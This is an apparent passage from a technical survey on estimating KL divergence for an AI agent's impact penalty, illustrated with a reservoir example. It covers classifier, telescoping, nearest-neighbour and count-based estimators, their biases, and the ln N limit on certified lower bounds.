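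The average of $e^{f}$ causes the problem. Bach (2026), in *A Spectral Framework for Closed-Form Relative Density Estimation*, warns that such averages of exponentials are unstable when estimated from samples. In the reservoir example, the highest of the 100,000 reference levels is around 4.4 and typically supplies more than half of the sum, but the exact average comes almost entirely from levels near 10. KLIEP fails for the same reason. It requires the ratio to average one over the reference samples, but the true ratio averages roughly 3 × 10⁻⁸ over them.

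### The density chasm

A classifier trained on the same reservoir data gives an unreliable estimate because it separates the two sets of levels perfectly. The agent's lowest level is around 5.6, well above the reference's highest. The true score $10x-50$ puts every sample on the correct side of 5 in about 94 per cent of draws. Doubling it to $20x-100$ leaves the classifications unchanged but lowers the loss, because each correct label gets a higher probability. It also doubles the estimated divergence to 100 nats. Tripling the true score lowers the loss again, so the estimate depends on when training stops and not on the data.

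Rhodes and colleagues call this failure the density chasm, and they isolated it in a test with one unknown parameter. The agent's distribution and the reference are both normal with mean zero, but the agent's standard deviation is 10⁻⁶ and the reference's is 1. The true log-ratio is 13.8 minus a multiple of $x^2$. They gave the classifier this form, fixed the constant at its true value, and left only the coefficient of $x^2$ to learn. A grid search can find the best value of a single parameter, so neither a wrong model nor poor optimization could explain an error. Yet with 10,000 samples, the best-fitting value was far from the true one.

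This happens because the nearest of 10,000 reference samples usually lies about 10⁻⁴ from zero, over twenty times further than any agent sample. Once the multiple is large enough to give that one reference sample a clearly negative score, the loss is nearly as low as it can be. The loss is therefore typically lowest at a multiple over a hundred times too small. Rhodes and colleagues found that exponentially more samples reduced the error only linearly. Training with the Nguyen-Wainwright-Jordan formula or a least-squares loss failed in the same way.

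They saw classifiers fail on a range of problems when the divergence exceeded roughly 20 nats, but classifiers can also fail at smaller divergences. In their own one-parameter test, the classifier fitted the log-ratio badly at a divergence of only 13.3 nats. Averaging that log-ratio would still give about 13.8 nats, but only because they supplied the constant, which no designer would know. Choi, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Density Ratio Estimation via Infinitesimal Classification*, show a classifier that misses much of the range of ratios between two-dimensional normal distributions 16 nats apart.

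Neural classifiers usually underestimate the divergence. Srivastava, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy*, trained one on two narrow normal distributions with a true divergence of 200 nats and got an estimate of 22. When they moved the distributions further apart, to 356 nats, they got 20. This is probably because an agent outcome with a score of 20 adds only about two billionths to the loss, so a higher score would barely reduce it. A penalty built on this classifier would not increase if an agent went from 200 to 356 nats.

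### Telescoping over intermediate distributions

Rhodes and colleagues' remedy is to make the classification harder. They place intermediate distributions $M_1,\dots,M_{K-1}$, which they call waymarks, between the agent and the reference, and use the identity

$$\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}=\ln\frac{P(x)}{M_1(x)}+\ln\frac{M_1(x)}{M_2(x)}+\dots+\ln\frac{M_{K-1}(x)}{Q(x)} .$$

A separate classifier output estimates each term from samples of two neighbouring distributions. Each sample blends a random agent outcome $x_P$ with a random reference outcome $x_Q$ as $\sqrt{1-a_k^2}\,x_P+a_k x_Q$, with $a_k$ rising from 0 to 1. For discrete outcomes, each sample takes some features from one outcome and the rest from the other. If the outcomes describe a river and its dam, a sample could combine the agent's river level with the reference's dam, a state that perhaps neither world ever produces. The identity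 still holds because the waymarks cancel.

In the one-parameter test, telescoping with 100 samples gave a better estimate than a single classifier with 100,000. In 320 dimensions, with 100,000 training samples, telescoping accurately estimated a divergence of 80 nats between two normal distributions. If the loss for any link falls close to zero during training, the two distributions in that link are still too far apart, and the chain needs more or better-spaced waymarks.

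Telescoping still requires an assumption about the empty region. For the reservoir, blending can produce waymarks with mean levels of 8, 6, 4 and 2, all with a standard deviation of 1. Each neighbouring pair is then only 2 nats apart, which is an easy problem for a classifier. But the identity adds up all the log-ratios at the same $x$, which for the penalty is an agent outcome, near 10.

| Levels the link trains on | Divergence between neighbours, nats | Average log-ratio at agent outcomes |
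|---|---|---|
| near 10 and 8 | 2 | 2 |
| near 8 and 6 | 2 | 6 |
| near 6 and 4 | 2 | 10 |
| near 4 and 2 | 2 | 14 |
| near 2 and 0 | 2 | 18 |

The log-ratios add up to the correct 50 nats, but the largest contribution comes from a classifier trained on levels around 2 and 0. Telescoping relies on each link's log-ratio keeping its shape far outside the link's training data. This works here because log-ratios between normal distributions of equal width are straight lines. Rhodes and colleagues noticed that links are used outside their training data, but reported no trouble from it in their experiments. They speculated that sharing parameters between the links helps.

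Srivastava and colleagues built a chain with three waymarks between normal distributions centred on −1 and 1, with widths of 0.1 and 0.2. Each link was accurate on its own training distribution, but the links and their total were clearly wrong on agent and reference outcomes.

### Infinitely many steps

Choi and colleagues let the number of intermediate distributions go to infinity. Write $\rho_t$ for a path of distributions that starts at the reference ($\rho_0=Q$) and ends at the agent ($\rho_1=P$). The sum becomes an integral:

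$$\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}=\int_0^1\frac{\partial}{\partial t}\ln\rho_t(x)\,dt .$$

The integrand is the time score, the rate at which the log-density of a fixed outcome changes along the path. Choi and colleagues prove that the ideal classifier between two distributions a tiny step $\Delta t$ apart outputs a probability of one half plus a quarter of the time score times $\Delta t$. Learning the time score is therefore the limit of training classifiers between neighbouring distributions on the path, as the number of classifiers grows and the step between neighbours shrinks.

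Nobody knows the true time score, but integration by parts turns the squared error of a network $s(x,t)$ into a loss that needs only samples. With equal weight on all times, and up to a constant, it is

$$2\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}[s(x,0)]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[s(x,1)]+\int_0^1\mathbb{E}_{\rho_t}\big[2\,\partial_t s(x,t)+s(x,t)^2\big]\,dt .$$

One network replaces the whole chain, and a numerical integrator adds up its outputs. Much of the work since then has refined this method. *Dequantified Diffusion-Schrödinger Bridge for Density Ratio Estimation* (2025) points out that a finite chain with more links takes more computation and may still leave neighbouring distributions too far apart, and it builds the path from a diffusion process instead. *Density Ratio Estimation with Conditional Probability Paths* (2025) separates the error due to the integrator's finite steps from the error due to the learned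 time score. *A Minimum Variance Path Principle* (2026) addresses which path to choose.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *One-Step Score-Based Density Ratio Estimation*, avoid numerical integration. They write the time score as $\sum_k h_k(x)\,g_k(t)$, where a network computes the coefficients $h_k$ and the $g_k$ are fixed types of curve with known integrals, so a single pass through the network gives the log-ratio. With 400 curves, evaluation on the CIFAR-10 image set took 38 seconds, against 284 for Choi and colleagues' method. On tables of real data, it was up to 68 times faster than methods that evaluate the network 75 times. More integration steps did not always help the older methods. On one data set, Choi and colleagues' method did better with 10 evaluations than with 50.

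These gains in speed and fit to the data don't settle what happens in the gap. Chen and colleagues' analysis assumes that every density on the path stays above some positive constant at every possible outcome. The path starts at the reference, so the assumption applies to the reference too. It excludes a reference that never produces the agent's outcomes, which is the most important case for a safety penalty to catch.

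### A third class in the gap

Srivastava and colleagues avoid the chain altogether. They add an auxiliary distribution $M$ that overlaps both the agent and the reference, and train one classifier to sort outcomes into three classes. With equally many samples per class, the classifier computes scores $h_P$, $h_Q$ and $h_M$ and assigns the agent a probability of $e^{h_P}/(e^{h_P}+e^{h_Q}+e^{h_M})$. The correct probability is $P/(P+Q+M)$. Dividing it by the corresponding expression for the reference gives

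$$\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}=h_P(x)-h_Q(x).$$

In one dimension they used a Cauchy distribution for $M$, whose heavy tails cover the gap. In higher dimensions they used several blended classes. Their benchmarks compare this method with a single two-class classifier and with telescoping. All the distributions below are normal, and the figures are in nats. The one-dimensional tests used 100,000 samples in total.

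| Test | True divergence | Two classes | Telescoping | Multinomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 dimension | 200 | 22 | 136 | 203 |
| 1 dimension, further apart | 356 | 20 | 208 | 360 |
| 40 dimensions, equal means | 20 | 11 | 15 | 19 |
| 40 dimensions, different means | 100 | 29 | 34 | 120 |
| 160 dimensions, different means | 136 | 25 | 69 | 134 |
| 320 dimensions, equal means | 80 | 23 | 73 | 88 |
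| 320 dimensions, different means | 240 | 25 | 100 | 217 |

The multinomial method is the most accurate in every row except the one for 320 dimensions and equal means, where telescoping is off by 7 nats and the multinomial method by 8. Its estimates can be too high or too low, and Srivastava and colleagues give no bound on the error. It also worked reasonably well on some distributions that didn't match its quadratic scores. For heavier-tailed Student distributions in 320 dimensions, it gave 114 nats when the true value was 103.

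Srivastava and colleagues prove that the formula is correct wherever any of the classes has positive density, given unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier. With finite data, the reference class still has no examples at the agent's outcomes. From the auxiliary samples there, the classifier learns that $h_Q$ is low but not how low. The quadratic form of the scores determines how low, and that form happens to be exact for the log-ratio of two normal distributions. The one-dimensional results support this, since they stayed the same with only 1,000 samples, too few to contain direct evidence about outcomes with a reference probability of $e^{-200}$.

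### Three reservoirs with the same samples

The divergence depends heavily on the shape we assume for the reservoir's reference distribution where we have no samples. If the distribution is normal even in its far tail, the divergence is 50 nats. If instead a valve sticks once in a million reference runs and the level ends up where the agent puts it, the divergence drops to 13.8 nats, the logarithm of a million. If a spillway makes levels above 5 impossible without the agent, the divergence is infinite.

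Nearly nine in ten batches of 100,000 reference runs contain neither a stuck valve nor a level above 5, so nothing in them distinguishes the three reservoirs. On such a batch, telescoping, time scores and multinomial classification each give the same answer for all three reservoirs. Their intermediate samples are blends of outcomes the designer already had, or draws from a distribution the designer picked, so they add no evidence about how often the reference reaches the agent's levels. Training on them makes a classifier better at extending the reference's visible shape into the gap, but checking whether the reference has that shape there takes more reference data or knowledge of valves and spillways.

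Some methods take the missing information from a model of the reference. *Flow-Based Density Ratio Estimation for Intractable Distributions with Applications in Genomics* (2026) estimates ratios from continuous normalizing flows, generative models that give a density for each observation, and applies the estimates to gene activity in single cells. Liu's estimator replaces the reference samples with the reference's score, $\nabla\ln Q$, which gives the direction in which its log-density rises fastest and how steeply it rises. For a vector field $v$, $\nabla\ln Q\cdot v+\nabla\cdot v$ averages to zero under the reference. Liu models the log-ratio as minus this quantity, up to a constant, and fits $v$ to agent outcomes alone. The fit yields a lower bound on KL(Q‖P), but averaging the fitted log-ratio over agent outcomes estimates KL(P‖Q).

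The reference model's slope at the agent's outcomes determines this method's estimate, but that slope can be almost unaffected by how rare those outcomes are in the reference world. Near a level of 10, the reference density with a sticking valve has almost the same slope whether the valve sticks once in a million runs or once in a billion. The slopes differ mainly between levels 6 and 7.5, where few agent outcomes fall.

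### Relative ratios

Another remedy is to estimate a quantity that stays small. Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, mix a share $a$ of the agent distribution into the denominator:

$$r_a(x)=\frac{P(x)}{a\,P(x)+(1-a)\,Q(x)}\;\le\;\frac1a .$$

The denominator now covers every outcome the agent produces, so the relative ratio needs no assumption about the reference in the empty region. Yamada and colleagues fit it by least squares, minimizing

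$$\frac a2\,\mathbb{E}_P[g^2]+\frac{1-a}2\,\mathbb{E}_Q[g^2]-\mathbb{E}_P[g]$$

over functions $g$ that are weighted sums of bell curves centred on the agent's samples. With a small penalty on the weights, solving one system of linear equations gives the answer. They show that the largest value of the ratio governs how fast the estimated divergence converges. The ordinary ratio can be unbounded even for two normal distributions, whereas the relative ratio never exceeds $1/a$. In their examples with 300 samples from each distribution, the fit generally improved as $a$ increased.

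Xu and colleagues use $a=\tfrac12$, which caps the relative ratio at 2, to measure how much generative models differ from real data. With 1,000 draws from each of two one-dimensional normal distributions, a neural network's estimate of the ordinary ratio could fall far below the true value where the reference density was close to zero, but its estimate of the relative ratio was much better.

The cap is harmless when comparing image generators, because a ratio near 2 already shows that the generator's output lacks some kind of real image. In a safety penalty, however, the cap removes what the designer wanted to measure. An example is the earlier agent that brings about a new outcome with probability 0.9, when its outcomes make up one per cent of the reference mixture.

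| Reference probability of the new outcome | KL(P‖Q), nats | KL from P to the mixture, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 5.9 | 3.8 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 12.1 | 3.9 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 18.3 | 3.9 |
| 0 | infinite | 3.9 |

The relative divergence can't exceed $\ln(1/a)$, here 4.6 nats, so it indicates that the agent does something unusual but barely depends on how unusual. It also no longer guarantees that an outcome impossible under the baseline stays impossible for the agent, because the agent's behavior now makes up one per cent of the baseline. Converting the relative ratio back with $r=(1-a)\,r_a/(1-a\,r_a)$ doesn't recover how unusual the behavior is. In this example $r_a$ is 99.989 for a reference probability of 10⁻⁶ and 99.99999 for 10⁻⁹, and no classifier or regression is precise enough to tell these apart.

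Bach avoids picking a single share. He writes the KL divergence as an average over all shares $\rho$ between 0 and 1, each with its own least-squares problem:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\int_0^1(1-\rho)\sum_x\frac{(P(x)-Q(x))^2}{\rho P(x)+(1-\rho)Q(x)}\,d\rho .$$

One can compute a lower bound on the divergence in closed form, without the unstable exponential, by describing outcomes with a fixed list of features and averaging those features and their products under $P$ and $Q$. As with Donsker-Varadhan, the bound is guaranteed to hold only when those averages are exact. Bach assumes that the ratio $P/Q$ lies between some positive number and its reciprocal, which again excludes outcomes that are impossible under the reference. Small shares also matter a lot. For an outcome that is a million times more likely under the agent, about half of the integral comes from shares below one in a thousand,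 where the denominator depends heavily on reference samples that may not exist.

Stein and de Frutos (2026), in *Approximating f-Divergences with Rank Statistics*, estimate divergence without using ratios. For an outcome that is a single number, they draw $K$ reference outcomes and count how many lie below an agent outcome. If the agent matches the reference, every count from 0 to $K$ is equally likely. The divergence of the actual counts from this uniform distribution is a lower bound on the true divergence. They tested the method in 2, 5 and 10 dimensions on a truncated normal distribution and a uniform one. Its estimates were close to the exact KL divergence and more accurate than a neural estimator's at small sample sizes, most visibly in 5 and 10 dimensions. But they added up one-dimensional estimates because the coordinates were independent, which a designer can't do when the features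 of an outcome depend on each other.

The rank estimate can never exceed $\ln(K+1)$, because there are only $K+1$ possible counts. For the reservoir with 100,000 reference levels, this cap is 11.5 nats, which is far below the 50 nats of the normal case and also below the 13.8 nats of the sticking valve. A cap like this is hard to avoid, because no lower bound on the KL divergence that holds with high confidence for all distributions can be much larger than the logarithm of the number of samples.

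## Nearest-neighbour estimates and the cost of dimension

Nearest-neighbour methods estimate the KL divergence from distances between outcomes, without training a classifier or assuming a shape for either distribution. Where the agent's outcomes lie close to one another but far from any reference outcome, the density ratio is probably high, and comparing these distances gives an estimate of the ratio.

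Suppose $d$ numbers describe each outcome, and the designer has $n$ agent outcomes and $m$ reference outcomes. For each agent outcome $x_i$, let $\varepsilon_i$ be the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the other agent outcomes, and $\nu_i$ the distance to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among the reference outcomes. Zhao and Lai (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of KL Divergence for Continuous Distributions*, analyse the standard estimator:

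$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac dn\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{\nu_i}{\varepsilon_i}+\ln\frac{m}{n-1}.$$

A ball of radius $\varepsilon_i$ around $x_i$ contains $k$ of the other $n-1$ agent outcomes, and its volume is proportional to $\varepsilon_i^d$. The agent's density there is therefore roughly proportional to $k/((n-1)\,\varepsilon_i^d)$, and the reference's to $k/(m\,\nu_i^d)$. Dividing the first by the second gives a density ratio of $(\nu_i/\varepsilon_i)^d\,m/(n-1)$, and the estimator averages its logarithm.

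In an example small enough to work by hand, an agent's samples of a reservoir's level are 4, 5 and 7, the reference samples are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and $k=1$.

| Agent level | Nearest other agent level, $\varepsilon$ | Nearest reference level, $\nu$ | $\ln(\nu/\varepsilon)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 away | 1 away | 0 |
| 5 | 1 away | 2 away | 0.693 |
| 7 | 2 away | 4 away | 0.693 |

The logarithms average 0.462, and $d$ is 1. The correction for sample sizes adds $\ln(4/2)=0.693$, because each agent level has four possible nearest neighbours among the reference levels but only two among the other agent levels. The estimate is 1.155 nats.

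Sometimes the designer has a formula for $Q$ and needs samples only from the agent. For this case, Li, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes*, use the exact reference density instead of a nearest-neighbour estimate. The divergence estimate then needs $\psi(k)-\ln k$ added to it, where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which approaches the logarithm as $k$ grows. Without this correction, the estimate is too high by 0.58 nats at $k=1$ and by 0.05 at $k=10$, however many samples there are. With samples from both worlds, the same error enters both density estimates and cancels.

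The estimator performs poorly when the two sets of samples are far apart. In the earlier reservoir example, the agent's levels are around 10 and the reference levels around 0, and the true divergence between the two normal distributions is 50 nats. With 100,000 samples of each and $k=1$, the estimate is typically about 13 nats. Moving the agent's levels to around 20 would raise the true divergence to 200 nats, but the estimate would rise by only about 1 nat because it depends on the logarithm of the gap between the samples.

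### How fast the error shrinks

Zhao and Lai bound the bias under two sets of assumptions. In the first, outcomes fill a bounded region without sharp corners, and both densities have bounded second derivatives and stay above some positive constant inside their regions. With $n$ samples from each world, the bias is then at most of order $(\ln n/n)^{1/d}$. Most of it comes from the edges of the region, where part of each ball lies outside, so the estimated density is too low. *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (Gao, Oh and Viswanath, 2016) finds the same effect when estimating entropy, where the bias away from the edges falls faster, roughly as $n^{-2/d}$.

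In the second case, the densities are smooth everywhere and may come arbitrarily close to zero. Zhao and Lai limit the tails by assuming that the chance of an agent outcome landing where either density is below $t$ is at most a constant times $t^\gamma$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. A normal distribution has $\gamma=1$ and the heavier-tailed Cauchy distribution has $\gamma=\tfrac12$. The bias is at most of order $n^{-2\gamma/(d+2)}\ln n$ and comes mainly from the tails, where neighbours are far away.

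If we ignore the logarithms and set the unknown constants to one, these rates give the following number of samples needed from each world to reach a bias of 0.1 nats.

| Dimensions | Bounded region | Smooth densities, $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 10⁶ |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 10⁵¹ |

The real constants could change these counts a lot, but they don't change the factor by which the number of samples must grow to reduce the bias by a given percentage. In the smooth case with 100 dimensions, doubling the number of samples reduces the bias by little more than one per cent.

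Zhao and Lai prove that, in the worst case, no estimator that relies only on the assumptions about the distributions can beat these rates by more than small factors. Some restriction on the distributions is necessary, because a density made of fine enough steps looks uniform in any finite sample.

By contrast, the variance falls roughly as $1/n$ in any number of dimensions if the density ratio has an upper limit. In high dimensions, estimates from repeated batches can therefore be close to one another but still wrong, so a small standard error is not evidence of accuracy.

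Zhao and Lai checked the rates by simulation in one, two and three dimensions, with $k=3$. For two uniform distributions on boxes, the bias fell as $n^{-1.01}$, $n^{-0.51}$ and $n^{-0.34}$, almost exactly as predicted. For two normal distributions with different means, the density ratio has no upper limit and their variance theorem doesn't apply. The variance fell more slowly in this case, as $n^{-0.94}$, $n^{-0.85}$ and $n^{-0.81}$.

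Chance also limits how small a divergence one can detect, even in a few dimensions. *A New Estimator of Kullback-Leibler Divergence via Shannon Entropy* (Çadırcı and Singull, 2026) uses a nearest-neighbour estimate to test whether data are normally distributed. In three dimensions with $k=1$, an estimate must exceed 0.149 nats to be significant at the 5 per cent level with 100 samples, and 0.044 nats with 1,000.

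### Bias in many dimensions

The factor $d$ in the formula makes the estimator very sensitive to errors in the distances in high dimensions. In 100 dimensions, a divergence of 10 nats corresponds to reference neighbours that are only about 10 per cent further away than agent neighbours, and a 1 per cent error in the distances changes the estimate by about 1 nat.

Suppose 100 independent features describe the world, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent shifts one of them by 2. The true divergence is 2 nats. With only a few runs, an outcome's nearest neighbour is hardly nearer than any other outcome. The squared distance averages 200 between two agent outcomes and 204 between an agent outcome and a reference outcome. The estimate is then about $50\ln(204/200)$, or 1 nat, half the true value. More runs would bring closer neighbours and improve the estimate, but very slowly.

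Aksoy, Bhattacharjee and Jung (2026), in *Implicit Hypothesis Testing and Divergence Preservation in Neural Network Representations*, measured a downward bias on images for which they could compute the true divergence. One class of image had a single white row and the other a single white column, and each pixel was then flipped with probability 0.1. The estimates were reliable for images between 6 and 15 pixels wide (36 to 225 pixels in total) but fell noticeably below the truth for larger ones. This is much better than the table of sample counts suggests, because the table's rates are for the hardest distributions that the assumptions allow. Very small images caused a different problem, probably because many of them were identical, so the distances between them were zero.

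Aksoy and colleagues choose $k$ by splitting one set of samples in half and estimating the divergence between the halves, which should be zero. They keep the $k$ whose average estimate is closest to zero. Any designer could easily run this check on the reference world, but it can't detect a bias that appears only when the two worlds differ.

Li and colleagues tested their one-sample version on normal distributions with 4, 10, 25 and 50 dimensions and up to 50,000 samples. With $k$ set to the square root of the sample size, it was reliable in 4 dimensions from about 5,000 samples. In higher dimensions, every version they tried became less stable. For a 25-dimensional problem, they added up one-dimensional estimates, as Stein and de Frutos did for independent coordinates. This shortcut is risky for a safety penalty because the sum misses changes in how outcomes depend on each other. If two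 valves used to fail independently and an agent makes them fail together, the sum is zero as long as each valve fails as often as before.

### When only the ratio is smooth

*The Nearest Neighbor Information Estimator is Adaptively Near Minimax Rate-Optimal* (Jiao, Gao and Han, 2017) studies the entropy of a single distribution, which is one of the two terms in the KL divergence. It proves that the nearest-neighbour estimate is close to the best possible for densities with up to two derivatives, even when their smoothness is unknown. But the estimate can't take advantage of further derivatives, because it gives equal weight to everything inside a ball.

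*Local polynomial density ratio estimation* (Holzmann and Meister, 2026) avoids this problem by fitting the ratio directly, and it requires only the ratio to be smooth. This is a natural assumption for an agent that changes little. Physical limits or schedules may give the reference world sharp peaks and edges, but these cancel in the ratio if the agent's world has the same ones. The paper's conditions allow densities too irregular for any method to estimate reliably on their own.

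Around each point, they fit a polynomial to the ratio by least squares, giving more weight to nearby samples. They use a small part of the data for this fit and the rest to estimate the divergence. Written with $\hat w$ for the fitted value of $P/Q$, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{agent}}\big[1+\ln\hat w\big]-\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{reference}}\big[\hat w\big].$$

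This is the Nguyen-Wainwright-Jordan lower bound with $f=1+\ln\hat w$, computed on fresh samples, so the estimate is too low on average. But a small error in the fit has only a second-order effect, because the bound is highest at the true ratio.

If the ratio has more than $d/2$ derivatives, the error falls as $n^{-1/2}$, as fast as for an ordinary average. With only $\beta$ derivatives, fewer than that, it falls as $n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+d)}$. If $\beta=2$ and the constants are again one, reaching an error of 0.1 nats takes about 3,200 samples in 10 dimensions, compared with a million for nearest neighbours. In 100 dimensions it still takes 10²⁶. The fast rate also takes a lot of computation, because in 10 dimensions each local polynomial needs at least 3,003 coefficients.

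The result also requires the ratio to lie between two known positive constants, so the designer has to rule out in advance that the agent makes any outcome more than, say, a thousand times more likely.

### Discrete outcomes

For discrete outcomes, such as combinations of yes-or-no facts, Bu, Zou and colleagues (2016) prove in *Estimation of KL Divergence* that every estimator has an infinite worst-case error if the ratio has no upper limit. This is true even with only two possible outcomes, and however many samples are used.

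The proof compares two reference worlds that are hard to tell apart by sampling. Suppose the agent floods a valley in half of its runs. The valley floods once in 2,000 runs in the first reference world, and with probability $e^{-1000}$ in the second. A batch of 1,000 reference runs contains no flood 61 per cent of the time in the first world and practically always in the second. The divergence is 3.1 nats in the first world and 499 in the second, so any estimate based on a batch without floods is far off in at least one of them. Choosing smaller flood probabilities can make the gap arbitrarily large.

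Bu and colleagues then assume that the ratio never exceeds some number $F$. With $K$ possible outcomes, the error can go to zero only if the numbers of samples grow faster than

$$\text{agent: }\max\!\Big(\frac{K}{\ln K},\,\ln^2F\Big),\qquad \text{reference: }\frac{KF}{\ln K}.$$

Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million possible outcomes. If no outcome is more than 1,000 times likelier under the agent, the formulas imply that the best estimator needs about 76,000 agent samples and 76 million reference samples, up to a constant factor. The simplest workable estimator counts how often each outcome occurs and adds a fraction of a count to every outcome's reference total so that no estimated reference probability is zero. It needs $\ln K$ times as many samples as the best estimator, here about 14 times.

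The factor $F$ appears only in the reference count because the difficult outcomes are common under the agent and rare under the reference. The divergence can't exceed $\ln F$, so if we set $F$ to 1,000, we also assume that the divergence is below 6.9 nats. To allow for 13.8 nats, we would have to set $F$ to a million and use a thousand times as many reference runs.

Smoothness doesn't help with discrete outcomes as it does with continuous ones. Bu and colleagues point out that neighbouring discrete outcomes can have very different probabilities, so samples of one give no information about the probability of the next.

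### Fewer dimensions than features

A world described by 100 numbers may vary in far fewer ways. For example, if rainfall and one valve setting determine all 100 water levels in a river system, the outcomes lie on a two-dimensional surface. The number of neighbours within a small distance $r$ then grows as $r^2$ instead of $r^{100}$, so the sample counts for 2 dimensions apply.

The designer has to use the right $d$, though. Aksoy and colleagues warn that the estimate is too high when the data occupy fewer dimensions than the formula assumes. With $d=100$ on a two-dimensional surface and equal sample sizes, a true divergence of 2 nats is estimated as about 100 nats. With the same $d$ and surface but ten times as many reference samples as agent samples, two identical worlds give an estimate of about −113 nats, because the correction for sample sizes no longer cancels their effect on the distances.

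Aksoy and colleagues avoid the problem by changing coordinates when they estimate divergences between the outputs of classifiers with $K$ classes. Adding the same number to all $K$ scores doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so they subtract the last score from the others and work with the $K-1$ differences.

The new coordinates work well only if the agent's outcomes lie on the same surface as the reference world's. If the agent breaks the link between rainfall and water levels, its outcomes leave that surface and the true divergence is infinite, but an estimate based only on rainfall and the valve setting could still be zero.

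### Which worlds count as close

The KL divergence doesn't depend on units. Gao and colleagues note that information measures of this kind stay the same under any one-to-one transformation of the outcomes. But distances between outcomes change, and so do estimates based on them. In their example, a uniform distribution on a rectangle with sides $\ell$ and $1/\ell$ has zero entropy for every $\ell$. Yet for any number of samples, a long enough rectangle makes the distances between neighbours, and therefore the estimated entropy, arbitrarily large.

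Zhao and Lai's formula accepts any norm as the measure of distance. The choice stops mattering with enough samples, but it can determine the estimate when there are few samples and many dimensions. For example, suppose a world has 99 ordinary features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and one feature that records whether a dam is standing. In the reference world, the dam falls once in a million runs. The agent always destroys it and changes nothing else, so the true divergence is 13.8 nats. With only a handful of runs from each world, the estimate depends on the distance the designer assigns between a standing dam and a fallen one.

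| Distance between standing and fallen dam | Estimated divergence, nats |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 14 |
| 100 | 197 |

At a distance of 1, ordinary variation in the other features hides the loss of the dam. A classifier could learn from the samples that the dam's state separates the two worlds, but a nearest-neighbour estimator uses whatever weights the designer gives it. Giving the dam a large weight means deciding in advance that dams matter, which a divergence penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

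## What no finite sample can certify

Classifiers, nearest neighbours and counts all produce an estimate of the divergence, but a designer who wants to enforce a limit also needs to know how far to trust that estimate. The usual answer is a confidence bound. A rule gives a 99 per cent lower bound if the number it computes from the samples is at most the true KL(P‖Q) in at least 99 per cent of batches. The rule is distribution-free if this holds for every P and Q.

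McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that no such rule can give large values. (Mutual information is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of two quantities and the distribution they would have if they were independent.) The theorem lets the rule use exact knowledge of $P$, so that only the reference is uncertain. Let $B$ be the rule's value on $N$ reference samples, and suppose it exceeds the true divergence with probability at most $\delta$ for every pair of distributions. Then for every $Q$ and every $N\ge2$,

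$$\Pr_{Q}\big(B\le \ln N\big)\;\ge\;1-4\delta .$$

A 99 per cent lower bound exceeds $\ln N$ in at most 4 per cent of batches of $N$ samples, even if the true divergence is infinite.

### The proof

The proof compares the true reference with a slightly altered one:

$$\tilde Q=\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)Q+\frac1N P .$$

In the reservoir example, $\tilde Q$ is the reference world with a sticking valve that, in one run out of $N$, leaves the water where the agent would have put it.

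Every outcome's probability under $\tilde Q$ is at least $1/N$ of its probability under the agent's distribution $P$, so the ratio $P/\tilde Q$ never exceeds $N$ and $\mathrm{KL}(P\|\tilde Q)$ is at most $\ln N$. The rule must also be valid for $\tilde Q$, so its output on samples from $\tilde Q$ exceeds $\ln N$ with probability at most $\delta$.

To draw a sample from $\tilde Q$, one can roll an $N$-sided die, take the outcome from $P$ if the die shows a one, and take it from $Q$ otherwise. The chance that $N$ rolls never show a one is $(1-1/N)^N$, which is at least a quarter and approaches 0.37 for large $N$. When that happens, the samples follow exactly the same distribution as samples from $Q$. Hence

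$$\delta\;\ge\;\Pr_{\tilde Q}\big(B>\ln N\big)\;\ge\;\tfrac14\,\Pr_{Q}\big(B>\ln N\big),$$

and multiplying by four gives the theorem.

The proof doesn't depend on how the rule works, so it covers every estimator described so far. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch et al., 2019) restates the theorem for the more common case where the designer has only samples of $P$ as well. The ceiling can't be higher in that case, because the designer knows less about the agent.

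The ceiling can be derived directly for the Donsker-Varadhan formula. A flexible network can give every agent sample a score of $F$ and every reference sample a score of 0, which makes the estimate $F$, however large $F$ is. But an outcome that the reference produces once in $N$ runs, and that a batch of $N$ misses at least a quarter of the time, might also score $F$. It would add $e^F/N$ to the average of $e^f$. A valid bound has to allow for this, so it can be at most $F-\ln(e^F/N)=\ln N$. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the 2018 paper that introduced MINE, a neural version of this formula. The paper concluded that the number of samples needs to grow only polynomially, but its proof used the range of the scores instead of the range of their exponentials.

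### Limits that a designer can still police

The ceiling is nearly attainable. Let $A$ be an event that the agent always causes, chosen before looking at the reference runs. If none of the $N$ reference runs contains $A$, then with confidence $1-\delta$ its reference probability is at most $\ln(1/\delta)/N$, because $N$ runs would all miss a more likely event with probability below $\delta$. By the data-processing inequality, the divergence is then at least $\ln N-\ln\ln(1/\delta)$. At 99 per cent confidence, this is 1.5 nats below the ceiling.

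| Reference samples | Ceiling $\ln N$, nats | This test certifies, nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| 100,000 | 11.5 | 10.0 |
| 1 million | 13.8 | 12.3 |
| 1 billion | 20.7 | 19.2 |
| 10¹³ | 29.9 | 28.4 |

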